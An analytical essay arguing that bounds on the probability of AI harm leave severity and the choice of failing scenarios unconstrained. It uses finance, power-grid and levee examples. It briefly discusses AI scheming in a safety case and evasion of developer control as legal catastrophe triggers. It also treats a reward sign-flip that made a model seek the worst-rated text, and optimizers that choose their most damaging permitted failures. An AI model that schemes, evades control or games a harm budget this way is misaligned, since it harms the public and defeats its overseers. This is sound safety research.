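# What a limit on the probability of harm leaves open: how severe the harm is and which cases fail

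## What a bound on the probability of harm says

A probabilistic safety guarantee is an assurance that a system will cause harm with no more than a stated probability, such as 1%. Spacecraft engineers plan landings under limits of this kind, banks put them on trading losses, and AI safety researchers now want them for AI systems that act with little human supervision. The guarantee limits how often harm occurs, but not how severe it is or which situations make up the permitted 1%. These omissions may be tolerable for a bridge, because nothing selects when it collapses. They can matter for an optimizer, meaning any procedure that searches for the option with the highest score, because it may score higher by failing in some situations than in others.

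### Harm events, allowances and losses

Take a system that acts in a world it does not fully control. Each state the world might be in is a scenario, and each scenario has its own probability. The harm event, written H, is the yes-or-no event that the safety specification counts as harm: the aircraft crashes or it lands, the file leaks or it stays private. A harm-probability bound is a guarantee that

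P(H) ≤ δ

where δ is the allowance, the probability of harm that the guarantee permits. If the scenarios are detailed enough to settle whether harm follows, P(H) is just the total probability of the scenarios in which the system fails. Those scenarios are the failing set. With 1,000 equally likely scenarios and an allowance of 1%, a system that fails in ten of them meets the bound, whichever ten they are.

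A separate number, the loss L, measures how bad an outcome is, in money, lives or whatever unit suits the case. Severity is the size of L when harm occurs. Conditional severity is the distribution of L given H, or its mean E[L | H] where an average is enough.

A limit on the probability of harm also needs a unit of exposure, because 1% per action and 1% per year are very different limits. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of harm. The agent has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.9²⁵) of causing harm at least once.

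### Where AI safety uses these bounds

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI against the specification, relative to the world model, and issues a certificate that others can audit. Ideally, the certificate is a proof that the system never violates the specification. A weaker certificate gives a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, which means that the true probability is never higher than the bound. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check), and places sound bounds at level 9.

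Even a proof that a policy meets its specification tends to give only a probability that it will do so in reality, because the proof relies on a world model that may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, the policy meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000 and there are 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90%.

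The framework doesn't require harm to be yes-or-no, so a specification could account for severity. Formally, a specification assigns each policy a value between 0 and 1, and it may include graded scores as long as they are bounded. The framework excludes unbounded scores so that a system can satisfy the specification completely, at which point the pressure to optimize further stops. The paper also mentions societal risk curves, which set a permitted yearly frequency for accidents of each size.

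Several later proposals treat harm as something that either happens or doesn't. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues define harm as a binary random variable and derive upper bounds on its probability. The bounds are for use in a guardrail, a check that blocks an AI's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls a predictor dangerous if deploying it would cause a harmful event H with more than a threshold probability. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate mobile apps, scores each action 1 if it would have an unsafe outcome and 0 if not, so messaging the wrong friend and emptying a bank account both score 1. It then uses past data to pick a cutoff so that a user who sets the risk budget at 0.01 gets, on average, no more than 1% harmful actions, provided that new actions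 are statistically similar to past ones.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, uses the same device. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes a cost that is 1 when the system enters a failure state and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost is essentially the probability of failure. Its failure states include a crashed spacecraft, a fallen robot, a dead patient, a bankrupt fund and a blackout.

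### Chance constraints, value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Operations researchers were writing such limits into optimization problems by the late 1950s, and Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, gave the method its name. A chance constraint requires that a condition hold with at least a given probability:

choose x to minimize cost(x), subject to P(g(x, s) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

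Here x is the decision, s is the scenario, and g(x, s) ≤ 0 is the condition. If the harm event H is a violation of this condition, the constraint is exactly P(H) ≤ δ.

Suppose a hospital needs 50 oxygen cylinders on 60% of days, 80 on 35% of days and 200 on the remaining 5%. It wants the smallest stock that falls short with probability at most 5%. That stock is 80 cylinders, which leaves the hospital 120 short on the worst days. If the worst days required 2,000 cylinders, the answer would still be 80.

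*Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981) is an early criticism of this feature. It compares chance-constrained programming with models that include the cost of making up a shortfall, and concludes that the method is seriously deficient as a modeling technique. It also finds little evidence that people who applied the method took the care it needs.

Finance has its own version. The value-at-risk of a loss at level δ is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability no more than δ:

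VaR_δ(L) = min{x : P(L > x) ≤ δ}

*Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002) interprets value-at-risk as the least capital an investor must add to stay solvent with the desired probability. Capping value-at-risk at c is the same as requiring P(L > c) ≤ δ, which is a chance constraint whose harm event is "the loss exceeds c". The constraint depends on the size of the loss only through whether it exceeds c.

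Expected shortfall measures what lies beyond the line. It is the average loss over the worst fraction δ of outcomes, and one way to compute it is to average the value-at-risk over all levels from 0 to δ:

ES_δ(L) = (1/δ) ∫₀^δ VaR_u(L) du

Much of the literature calls expected shortfall "conditional value-at-risk", or CVaR. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) proves that the two are the same quantity.

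Suppose a trader faces 100 equally likely days. On 90 of them the loss is zero, on five it is 10, on four it is 20, and on one it is 500. Exactly five days are worse than 10, so the value-at-risk at the 5% level is 10. The expected shortfall at that level is the average of the five worst days, (4 × 20 + 500) / 5 = 116. If the worst day's loss rises from 500 to 50,000, value-at-risk is still 10, but expected shortfall rises to 10,016. Acerbi and Tasche object to value-at-risk because it takes no account of severity in this way. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, add that expected shortfall is practical to use because linear programming can handle it even in large problems, including those built on a finite list of scenarios.

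### The two missing quantities

Expected loss splits into a part that comes from harm and a part that does not:

E[L] = P(H) · E[L | H] + P(not H) · E[L | not H]

The bound constrains only P(H), and therefore P(not H) = 1 − P(H). It doesn't constrain the average loss when harm occurs or the average loss when it doesn't. Two systems that each cause harm 1% of the time and lose nothing otherwise both meet a 1% bound, even if system A loses 10 when it fails and system B loses 10,000.

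| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 1% | 1% |
| Loss when harm occurs | 10 | 10,000 |
| Expected loss | 0.1 | 100 |
| Value-at-risk at the 1% level | 0 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall at the 1% level | 10 | 10,000 |
| Expected shortfall at the 5% level | 2 | 2,000 |

An inspector who checks only whether P(H) ≤ 1% will pass both. Value-at-risk at the 1% level does not distinguish them either. It is zero for both, because in each case the loss exceeds zero with probability exactly 1%. Expected shortfall does distinguish them, but it equals conditional severity only when the harmful outcomes exactly fill the fraction it averages over. At the 5% level, it averages the 1% of outcomes that are harmful with 4% that are harmless, so it is one fifth of the conditional severity.

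The first missing quantity is the distribution of L given H, and the second is the distribution of scenarios given H. Two self-driving cars might each fail on 1% of trips, with L = 10 for each failure. The first car's failures are scattered over all kinds of roads and weather. The second car fails on every trip in heavy snow, which covers 1% of trips. Every figure in the table would be the same for both cars. But a passenger who takes the second car out in heavy snow is certain to experience a failure, and anyone with a weather forecast can predict it.

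The two quantities are connected, in one direction. If L(s) is the loss from failing in scenario s, then

E[L | H] = Σ P(s | H) · L(s)

where the sum runs over the failing set. Whoever knows which scenarios fail, and what each failure costs, can work out the severity; knowing the severity does not reveal the scenarios. Systems A and B might even operate in the same world. Let there be 1,000 equally likely scenarios, in 990 of which a failure costs 10 and in ten of which it costs 10,000. A system that fails in ten of the cheap scenarios is system A, and one that fails in the ten expensive ones is system B. The choice of failing set accounts for the entire difference between them, and the bound permits either choice.

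### Why people use them anyway

A probability bound has the advantage of needing no scale of severity. It is easier to agree on a line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes than to place a leaked medical record, a broken leg and a power cut on one numerical scale. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method works with any yes-or-no definition of harm. People can still dispute where the line falls, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague at its edges.

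People can also check a bound on the probability of harm by counting failures. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard statistical formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to turn k failures in N independent trials of a software tool into an upper bound on its failure rate. With no failures, the bound at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), so 299 clean trials are enough to support a bound of 1%. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without intervention, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The same formula, with each mile as a trial, gives a higher bound of about three in a million.

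Counting harms in trials bounds the probability of harm only if the trials resemble the conditions of use. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also have to assume that tool failures occur independently of anything an attacker does. Even when these conditions hold, a tester who has seen 299 trials without harm has learned nothing about how severe a harm would be.

The probability that at least one of several harms occurs is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, however they are correlated, so a safety team can divide a limit on the total probability among different dangers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this in an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. One branch of the case is the claim that harms without human malice have a probability below 1 in 20,000. The paper allots half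 of that to mistakes and half to scheming, an AI agent's covert pursuit of aims that its operators do not share. Value-at-risk can't be divided this way, because the value-at-risk of a total can exceed the sum of its parts. Tasche gives an example of two independent losses that each have a value-at-risk of 98 at the 1% level, while their total has a value-at-risk of about 203.

Finally, in some cases any violation is about as bad as any other. A probe that crashes on Mars is lost whether it hits the ground at 200 or 400 kilometers an hour. E[L | H] is then close to constant, so limiting P(H) limits the expected loss from harm in proportion, and no rules are needed to limit severity directly. Blackouts, by contrast, vary widely in severity, and a limit on the probability of "a blackout" applies equally whether the power fails on one street or across a continent.

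## How severe a permitted failure can be

A limit on the probability of harm can still allow a large average harm, depending on how large the losses can get, how quickly larger losses become rarer, and what the system does after it fails.

### When δ limits the expected loss

Suppose that no failure can cost more than a maximum, Lmax. The part of the expected loss that comes from harm then has a ceiling too:

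P(H) · E[L | H] ≤ δ · Lmax

Suppose an AI agent shops with a prepaid card holding $500. If it misspends money on at most 1% of trips, misspending costs its owner at most $5 a trip on average. This limit holds however the agent goes wrong, because it can't spend more than the card holds.

Unless the size of the loss is also capped, limiting the probability of harm to δ does not limit the expected loss. A loss of M/δ that occurs with probability δ adds M to the expected loss, and M can be any number. Lowering δ from 1% to 0.001% only means that a loss must be a thousand times larger to add the same amount.

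A very high ceiling is not much better than none. About 8 billion people are alive, so a failure that kills everyone costs 8 billion lives. Holding the expected number of deaths to one requires

δ ≤ 1 / (8 × 10⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰

over whatever period the bound covers. Nobody could establish this by counting clean trials. By the Clopper–Pearson formula, a tester would need about 24 billion of them, without a single harm, to support the bound at 95% confidence. For comparison, the example safety case that limits harms without human malice to 1 in 20,000 would allow up to 400,000 expected deaths. That figure is a worst case, which assumes that every permitted failure kills everyone. But the bound on probability doesn't rule the worst case out, so anyone who thinks the true figure is far lower needs a separate reason for thinking so.

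### Heavy tails

One such reason would be knowledge of how fast large losses thin out. A common model for losses that thin out slowly is the Pareto distribution, in which

P(L > x | H) = (m / x)^α for x ≥ m

Here m is the smallest loss that counts as harm, and the exponent α sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. Suppose harm means an event with at least 50 deaths, and α = 1. Then half of all harm events kill more than 100 people, one in ten kills more than 500, and one in 100,000 kills more than 5 million. The mean death toll is infinite because each tenfold range (50 to 500, 500 to 5,000 and so on) adds about 115 deaths to it, and there are infinitely many ranges.

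Small changes in the exponent make a large difference:

| Exponent α | Mean deaths per harm event | Death toll that one event in 100,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 16,000 |
| 1.5 | 150 | 108,000 |
| 1.1 | 550 | 1.8 million |
| 1 | infinite | 5 million |

When the mean loss from a failure is infinite, the expected loss is infinite for any allowed failure probability δ above zero, so cutting δ from 1% to a millionth of 1% does not reduce it.

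Real death tolls have an upper limit. If the distribution with α = 1 stops at 8 billion, its mean is about 945. If the permitted probability of harm is 1%, harm then adds about nine expected deaths, while δ · Lmax allows 80 million. Knowing the shape of the tail can therefore lower the estimate of expected harm greatly, but the shape is hard to learn from data. About 39% of the mean comes from events with more than 5 million deaths, which make up one event in 100,000. A statistician with records of 1,000 harm events has a 99% chance of having seen none that large, and an average taken from those records will probably be too low. For AI catastrophes the exponent is unknown, and records from today's systems might not apply to more powerful ones.

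### Legal and company definitions of catastrophe

The definitions of catastrophe now in force for AI set a minimum level of harm but no maximum. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the three US states that have enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models: California, New York and Illinois. The first of these laws was California's, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack, or evading the control of the developer or user.

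Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version of the state's RAISE Act that dealt with "critical harms", meaning 100 or more people dead or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in damage. The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, instead adopts California's thresholds and nearly all of its wording. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same thresholds.

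OpenAI sets a much higher threshold. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for managing the most serious risks from its models, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says in a footnote that it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms. The definition dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach.

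None of these definitions has an upper limit on severity. California's covers both an incident that injures 51 people and one that kills 8 billion. The laws require large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but they don't set a maximum probability of harm or specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material". If a developer used the legal definition as its harm event H and proved that P(H) ≤ δ, its guarantee wouldn't distinguish between those two incidents. A separate probability limit for each size of harm would distinguish them, and the California and New York laws permit developers to use thresholds with several tiers.

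Because the threshold applies to a "single incident", ten separate incidents with 40 deaths each would kill 400 people without any of them reaching it. The laws partly make up for this gap by also requiring developers to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control that causes any death or bodily injury.

### Violation size on a power grid

Electrical engineers have measured how large failures are when only their probability is limited. Grid operators decide how much each power station should generate before they know exactly how much wind and sun there will be or how much electricity people will use. In *Chance-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow*, Roald and Andersson (2017) choose the cheapest plan under which each limit on generator output, voltage and current holds with at least a set probability. They point out that these chance constraints do not describe what happens when a limit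 is broken.

Permitted failures vary a good deal in severity. A power line may carry slightly too much current for a short time, which operators can tolerate or fix by shifting generation elsewhere. But a generator at its maximum output can't produce more, so the automatic controls may leave supply and demand out of balance until somebody steps in.

To see how the allowance affects the size of violations, Roald and Andersson solved the planning problem for allowances from 0.01 to 0.15, in steps of 0.01. They tested each plan on 2,000 random samples of the fluctuations and recorded how far each limit was exceeded, counting zero when it held. They averaged these amounts over the samples and took the largest average for each type of limit. This average generally grew with the allowance, but at some steps it shrank. They conclude that engineers who care about the size of violations do better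 to control it directly.

This is modest evidence. Samples without a violation count as zero, so the average combines how often a limit fails with how badly it fails and isn't the conditional severity. More frequent violations raise the average even if their size stays the same, which makes the occasional drops more interesting, though some could be noise. With an allowance of 0.01, only about 20 of the 2,000 samples violate any given limit whose allowance the plan fully uses, and the worst limit may change between steps. The samples also came from a normal distribution, which has thin tails. The general trend was reassuring, since smaller allowances usually brought smaller violations, whereas a value-at-risk limit can leave investors with larger losses than they would have had without it.

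The same paper describes a more worrying case, which arises when grid operators plan for the sudden loss of a line or a power station. One proposed method weights the probability of violations after such an outage by the probability of the outage itself, so it permits violations to be very likely after a rare enough outage. For instance, a total allowance of 1% places no restriction on what happens after an outage with a probability of 0.1%, because even certain failure would use only a tenth of the allowance. Roald and Andersson warn that the effect on the grid could be catastrophic, and suggest that a simple rule of thumb may be safer, such as allowing twice the usual violation probability after an outage.

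### Stopping, drifting and reversing

The severity of a failure also depends on what the system does after it fails. For example, if the heating controller in a large building stops, the building gets cold and people put on coats. If the controller's temperature sensor drifts by a fraction of a degree each month, the rooms slowly become more uncomfortable until someone complains. If an installer has wired the controller backwards, it heats hardest when the building is already too hot. All three are heating failures, and they might all have the same probability.

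The more capable a goal-pursuing system is, the more its possible failures differ in severity. If it stops, people lose whatever it was doing for them, which can be serious in a hospital, but the system does nothing to make the loss worse. If its goal has drifted from what people wanted, the damage depends on how far the goal has moved and how long people take to notice. If its goal is reversed, the system searches for the outcomes people rated worst, using the same ability that made it useful, so a more capable system does more damage.

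*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes such a failure on a small scale at OpenAI. The researchers were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly, but a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the model earned more for text that people would rate lower. That would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the term meant to keep the model's writing close to ordinary English, so the text stayed fluent. Because raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem only when it had finished.

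Nobody was hurt, since the model could only write text. But the bug made its output close to the worst that the rating instructions described, rather than random in quality, because the training process had a detailed measure of what people disliked and optimized for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* discusses the same danger in much more powerful systems. A hyperexistential risk is a risk of an outcome worse than extinction, such as a future of endless suffering. Yudkowsky proposes that designers keep an AI far from any design that would cause such an outcome, so that no single error could turn it into one. An AI that contained a complete and accurate description of human values would fail this test, because reversing one sign would make it pursue whatever humans value least. An AI that contained only what it needed for a limited task would be much further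 from that outcome.

Yudkowsky also considers a decoy. The designers would pick an arbitrary, harmless object, such as a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it, and have the AI's goal rank that object's existence as the worst possible outcome. If the sign of the goal flipped, the AI would fill the world with these pieces of paper. That could still kill everyone, but it would not torture them. The decoy works only if the error reverses the whole goal, including the decoy. It would not protect against a bug that reversed the description of human values before the designers added the decoy.

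This kind of separation may make the worst outcomes less likely but raise P(H), because an AI that knows less about what people value might do ordinary damage more often. A developer who only had to meet a bound on P(H) would then have a reason to choose a design without the separation.

### Safety measures that postpone failure

All the cases so far concern how badly a given system might fail. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that safety measures can make the eventual failure worse by letting a system become more powerful before it fails. Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would improve her grip. It is kinder to refuse, because with the chalk she would climb higher and fall from a greater height.

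The argument for AI has four premises:

1. Certain Failure: a safety failure will occur.
2. Getting Worse: the more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: the expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. Common Decency: if people expect an action to make things go worse, they shouldn't take it.

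Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that people shouldn't provide safety measures. They offer it as a puzzle rather than simply recommending that people give up on safety, and anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant has to say which premise is false. In a footnote, they define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, and remark that the choice of definition is delicate. They don't object to sterilizing surgical instruments or using maintenance checklists for aircraft, because a sterile scalpel doesn't grow more dangerous over time.

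Much depends on Certain Failure, as a small calculation shows. Suppose AI grows more powerful each year, so that a first failure in year t kills 10,000 × t people, and we count only the first failure. If it hasn't happened yet, its chance of happening in a given year is 10% without safety measures and 1% with them.

| | Without safety measures | With safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure within 20 years | 88% | 18% |
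| Average deaths, if failure comes within 20 years | 72,000 | 102,000 |
| Expected deaths over 20 years | 64,000 | 19,000 |
| Expected deaths with no time limit | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

With no time limit, failure is certain in both columns, and safety measures make the expected death toll ten times higher, consistent with the argument. Over 20 years, the measures raise the expected death toll given failure from 72,000 to 102,000, but they cut the probability of failure by a much larger factor, so overall expected deaths fall by about two thirds. The argument's claim that a lower P(H) can go with a higher E[L | H] is therefore correct, but whether that trade is bad depends on how long the risk lasts.

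**Optimism.** The first reply that Cappelen and colleagues consider is to deny Certain Failure. They note that expecting fewer disasters isn't enough, because if disasters are rarer, the next one comes later and is therefore worse. The optimist has to believe that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. Every safety mechanism depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can be ("Bottlenecking"). Near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, whereas causing damage takes no precision (the "Perfection Barrier"). And if AI itself helps to improve safety, so that safety and danger grow at the same pace, random fluctuations will at some point put danger ahead ("Equilibrium Fluctuation"). Even a brief period with danger ahead is enough for disaster, they argue, and the later it comes, the worse the disaster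 will be.

These are reasons to think that the risk will never be zero, but that doesn't make failure certain. If the chance of failure is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance of avoiding failure forever is about 81%. Bottlenecking is the most important of the three objections because a fixed minimum risk each year, however small, does make failure certain eventually. The paper argues that such a minimum is realistic but doesn't estimate how high it is. If it were one in a million a year, failure would typically take hundreds of thousands of years.

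Holists look beyond the first failure. Some say that people learn from failures, and learn more from serious ones. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if the argument holds for one climb, it holds for each later climb, and that the same bottlenecks slow learning. In a footnote, they admit they have no conclusive reply to someone who thinks that a sufficiently bad first failure would end all climbing for good. Other holists say that the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe, a claim Cappelen and colleagues consider too speculative to rely on.

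In a further version, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times deadlier, because the town is then attacked first, but the police should obviously still save it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but reply that AI is different, because nobody can be sure that the later catastrophes will come whatever people do, and a good safety record could attract funding and bring those catastrophes forward.

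The paper classifies Holism as an objection to the Comparison premise. The terrorist example seems to me to count against Getting Worse instead, because if the police act, the first attack is larger, as Comparison requires, but the world is better.

The remaining reply is that Getting Worse is false because people can limit the damage when a failure comes, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures, such as developing an antiviral drug for a virus that an AI is about to release. But they expect mitigation of a final catastrophe to face the same barriers as prevention and to be harder, because undoing damage takes more precision than causing it and no one can bring back the dead.

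Mitigation can change when failures happen. Spreading out the possible dates around the same average can increase the expected damage if damage grows at an increasing rate over time. For example, if a failure in year t does t² units of damage, a failure that is certain to come in year 10 does 100 units, while one that is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average.

Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them on the way down, so she might fall from a greater height and still hit the ground less hard. That puts Getting Worse in doubt, and Cappelen and colleagues concede that such handles could be a great idea. Their argument is much weaker against measures that also make failure less severe than against those that only make it less likely.

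The argument doesn't apply to a pause in AI development, for another reason. Persuading the climber to stay at four feet, or to come down, is also a safety measure, but it doesn't raise the height of her fall, so Comparison is false for it. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this. In their conclusion, they list a decision not to build very powerful AI among the replies that deserve more study, and they name a ban on certain research as one policy that their argument might support. So the argument counts only against safety work that allows development to continue.

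If a pause ends and development resumes where it left off, but with better safety techniques, the remaining development is safer. A pause that only some countries observe may do little to reduce harm. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss this problem in their replies to critics of a different paper. They think that a precautionary principle, ideally applied, would require a ban at some point, partly because each year of development makes AI harder to remove from society. But they expect that a ban in Europe alone would have little effect on the total harm while the United States and China continued development.

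### The levee effect

Flood control offers a test of this pattern because people have long built levees and towns behind them. A levee keeps out ordinary floods, so the land behind it looks safe and people move there. When a flood does come over the top, it damages more houses. Geographers call this the levee effect. The levee corresponds to the chalk in the climbing argument, which makes a fall less likely, and the number of people behind it corresponds to the height, which makes a fall worse.

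In *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, Ding and colleagues (2023) found that urban land on floodplains across the contiguous United States expanded faster once a levee was in place, and that this acceleration was larger than in the surrounding counties. Ferdous and colleagues (2020) studied the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where a levee has stood on only one bank since the 1960s and the authorities have maintained it only in places. They compared two urban and five rural areas with different levels of protection and found that population had grown more where protection was better. When the river flooded in 2017, death rates were higher in the better protected areas, which suggests that protection may also have made people less prepared.

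Seven areas along one river are limited evidence, and causation may partly run the other way, since governments tend to build levees where they expect towns to grow. Still, the evidence supports the counterparts of Comparison and Getting Worse: more people live behind a levee when it fails, and a failure can be worse for that reason.

Levees can still be worth building. If a levee reduces flooding from once in ten years to once in a hundred, the average yearly loss falls as long as each flood does less than ten times as much damage as before, and the studies of settlement behind levees don't show a tenfold increase. The climbing argument leaves out this saving because it covers only the first failure, whereas a town can be flooded, rebuilt and flooded again. After an AI catastrophe that people could not recover from, there would be no later failures to average over. Towns also have an option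 similar to the handles on the rock. A council can build the levee and forbid new houses behind it, which keeps floods rare without putting more people in their way.

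## Which scenarios an optimizer lets fail

An optimizer under a limit on the probability of harm can often choose which scenarios fail, because it can take precautions in some and skip them in others. A council that builds a levee has no such choice about which floods come over the top. The optimizer scores highest by skipping precautions in the scenarios where they would lower its score most.

### The cutoff rule

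Suppose an optimizer observes which scenario it is in before it acts, and can then either avoid harm or let it happen. The gain from failing, g(s), is how much higher it scores in scenario s if it lets harm happen. Usually this is what the precautions would have cost. If p(s) is the probability of the scenario and f(s) is the probability that the optimizer lets harm happen there, its problem is to

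maximize Σ p(s) · f(s) · g(s), subject to Σ p(s) · f(s) ≤ δ

Consider a plan that fails in a scenario where failing gains 5, but avoids harm in another where failing would gain 50. The optimizer can move 0.1 percentage points of failure from the scenario worth 5 to the one worth 50. P(H) stays the same, and the expected score rises by 0.001 × (50 − 5) = 0.045. A plan that leaves room for such a swap isn't optimal. The best plan therefore fails in the scenario with the largest gain, then in the one with the next largest, and so on until it has used up the allowance or failing no longer gains anything. In other words, there is a cutoff λ such that

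f(s) = 1 if g(s) > λ, and f(s) = 0 if g(s) < λ

In a scenario exactly at the cutoff, the optimizer may fail only some of the time, just often enough to use up the rest of the allowance.

A scenario's probability has no effect on its place in the ranking. If one scenario is twice as likely as another, failing in it brings twice the expected gain but also uses twice as much of the allowance. The loss L(s) has no effect either, unless the objective includes it.

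Often an action only makes harm more likely. The optimizer then picks the action with the highest value of

reward − λ · P(H | scenario, action)

so an action that gains 10 for a 50% chance of harm ranks equally with one that gains 20 for certain harm. The cutoff has become a price, charged per unit of probability.

The same trade-off appears in problems with many steps. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023), Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues study controllers that must stay within safe limits for a whole run with at least a given probability. They show that the problem amounts to minimizing expected cost minus a fixed reward, λ, for each run completed safely. Their algorithm searches for the smallest λ that makes the controller safe enough. They warn that when every safe action has a high cost, the optimal policy may favor actions that are likely to be unsafe.

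The rule is close to a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. Suppose a clinic may wrongly flag at most 1% of healthy patients and wants to catch as many sick ones as it can. According to the lemma, it should rank the possible test results by how much more common each is among the sick than among the healthy, then flag results from the top of the list down to a cutoff. Each flagged result uses up some of the permitted false alarms, as each failing scenario uses up some of δ, and the ratio used for ranking corresponds to the gain from failing. Like the rule, the lemma sometimes requires a coin toss at the cutoff, because flagging the next result every time may exceed what is left of the allowance.

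### A power-grid controller

Imagine a controller that runs a regional power grid as cheaply as it can, provided that the probability of a blackout is at most 1% on any day. On 94% of days the grid has plenty of capacity, and letting the power fail would save nothing. The remaining 6% are days of four kinds, with gains and losses in millions of dollars:

| Scenario | Probability | Gain from failing | Loss from failing |
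|---|---|---|---|
| Busy afternoon | 0.04 | 1 | 2 |
| Heat wave | 0.01 | 5 | 20 |
| Gas shortage | 0.005 | 20 | 500 |
| Regional emergency | 0.005 | 50 | 10,000 |

Under the cutoff rule, the controller lets the power fail in every regional emergency and every gas shortage. Together these have a probability of exactly 1%, the most the bound allows, so the controller keeps the power on every other day. The next table compares this plan with two others that also meet the bound. One spreads the blackouts over all four kinds of strained day in proportion to their probability, so each strained day has a one-in-six chance of a blackout. The other confines the blackouts to busy afternoons.

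| Where blackouts occur | Expected gain per day | Expected loss per day | Average loss per blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas shortages and regional emergencies | 0.35 | 52.5 | 5,250 |
| Spread in proportion to probability | 0.07 | 8.8 | 880 |
| Busy afternoons only | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 |

Each day, the plan the controller ranks highest saves $350,000 and costs everyone else $52.5 million. Its expected loss is six times that of the spread-out plan and more than 2,000 times that of the plan confined to busy afternoons.

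If the regulator halves the allowance to 0.5%, the expected loss falls only from 52.5 to 50. The controller stops failing in gas shortages, where failure benefits its objective least, but still fails in every regional emergency. The average loss per blackout therefore nearly doubles, to 10,000. Tightening the bound further reduces the expected loss in proportion, because all the remaining failures occur in emergencies.

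The controller behaves this way because its objective leaves out the losses. If it counted them in full, the net gain from failing would be negative in all four scenarios (−1, −15, −480 and −9,950), and the controller would never let the power fail, with or without a bound. Designers can have reasons to leave the losses out. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, discuss a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The controller's score is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate for that score to include the losses from an explosion, for example when lives are at stake. Instead, they keep the probability of an explosion below a threshold.

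Geibel and Wysotzki say that the goal is to maximize the yield within the risk threshold, not to minimize the risk. Their algorithm gives the yield more and more weight relative to the risk until the risk exceeds the threshold. A method like this accepts more risk whenever doing so increases the yield and the limit allows it, so under a 1% limit the probability of harm tends to rise to 1%.

### Whether lucrative failures are the worst ones

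In the power-grid example, scenarios with larger gains from failure also have larger losses. Whether this holds in a real system is an empirical question. Selecting the failures with the largest gains does more harm than spreading failures across all the scenarios where failing brings a gain, but only if the average loss is higher in the selected scenarios than across all of them.

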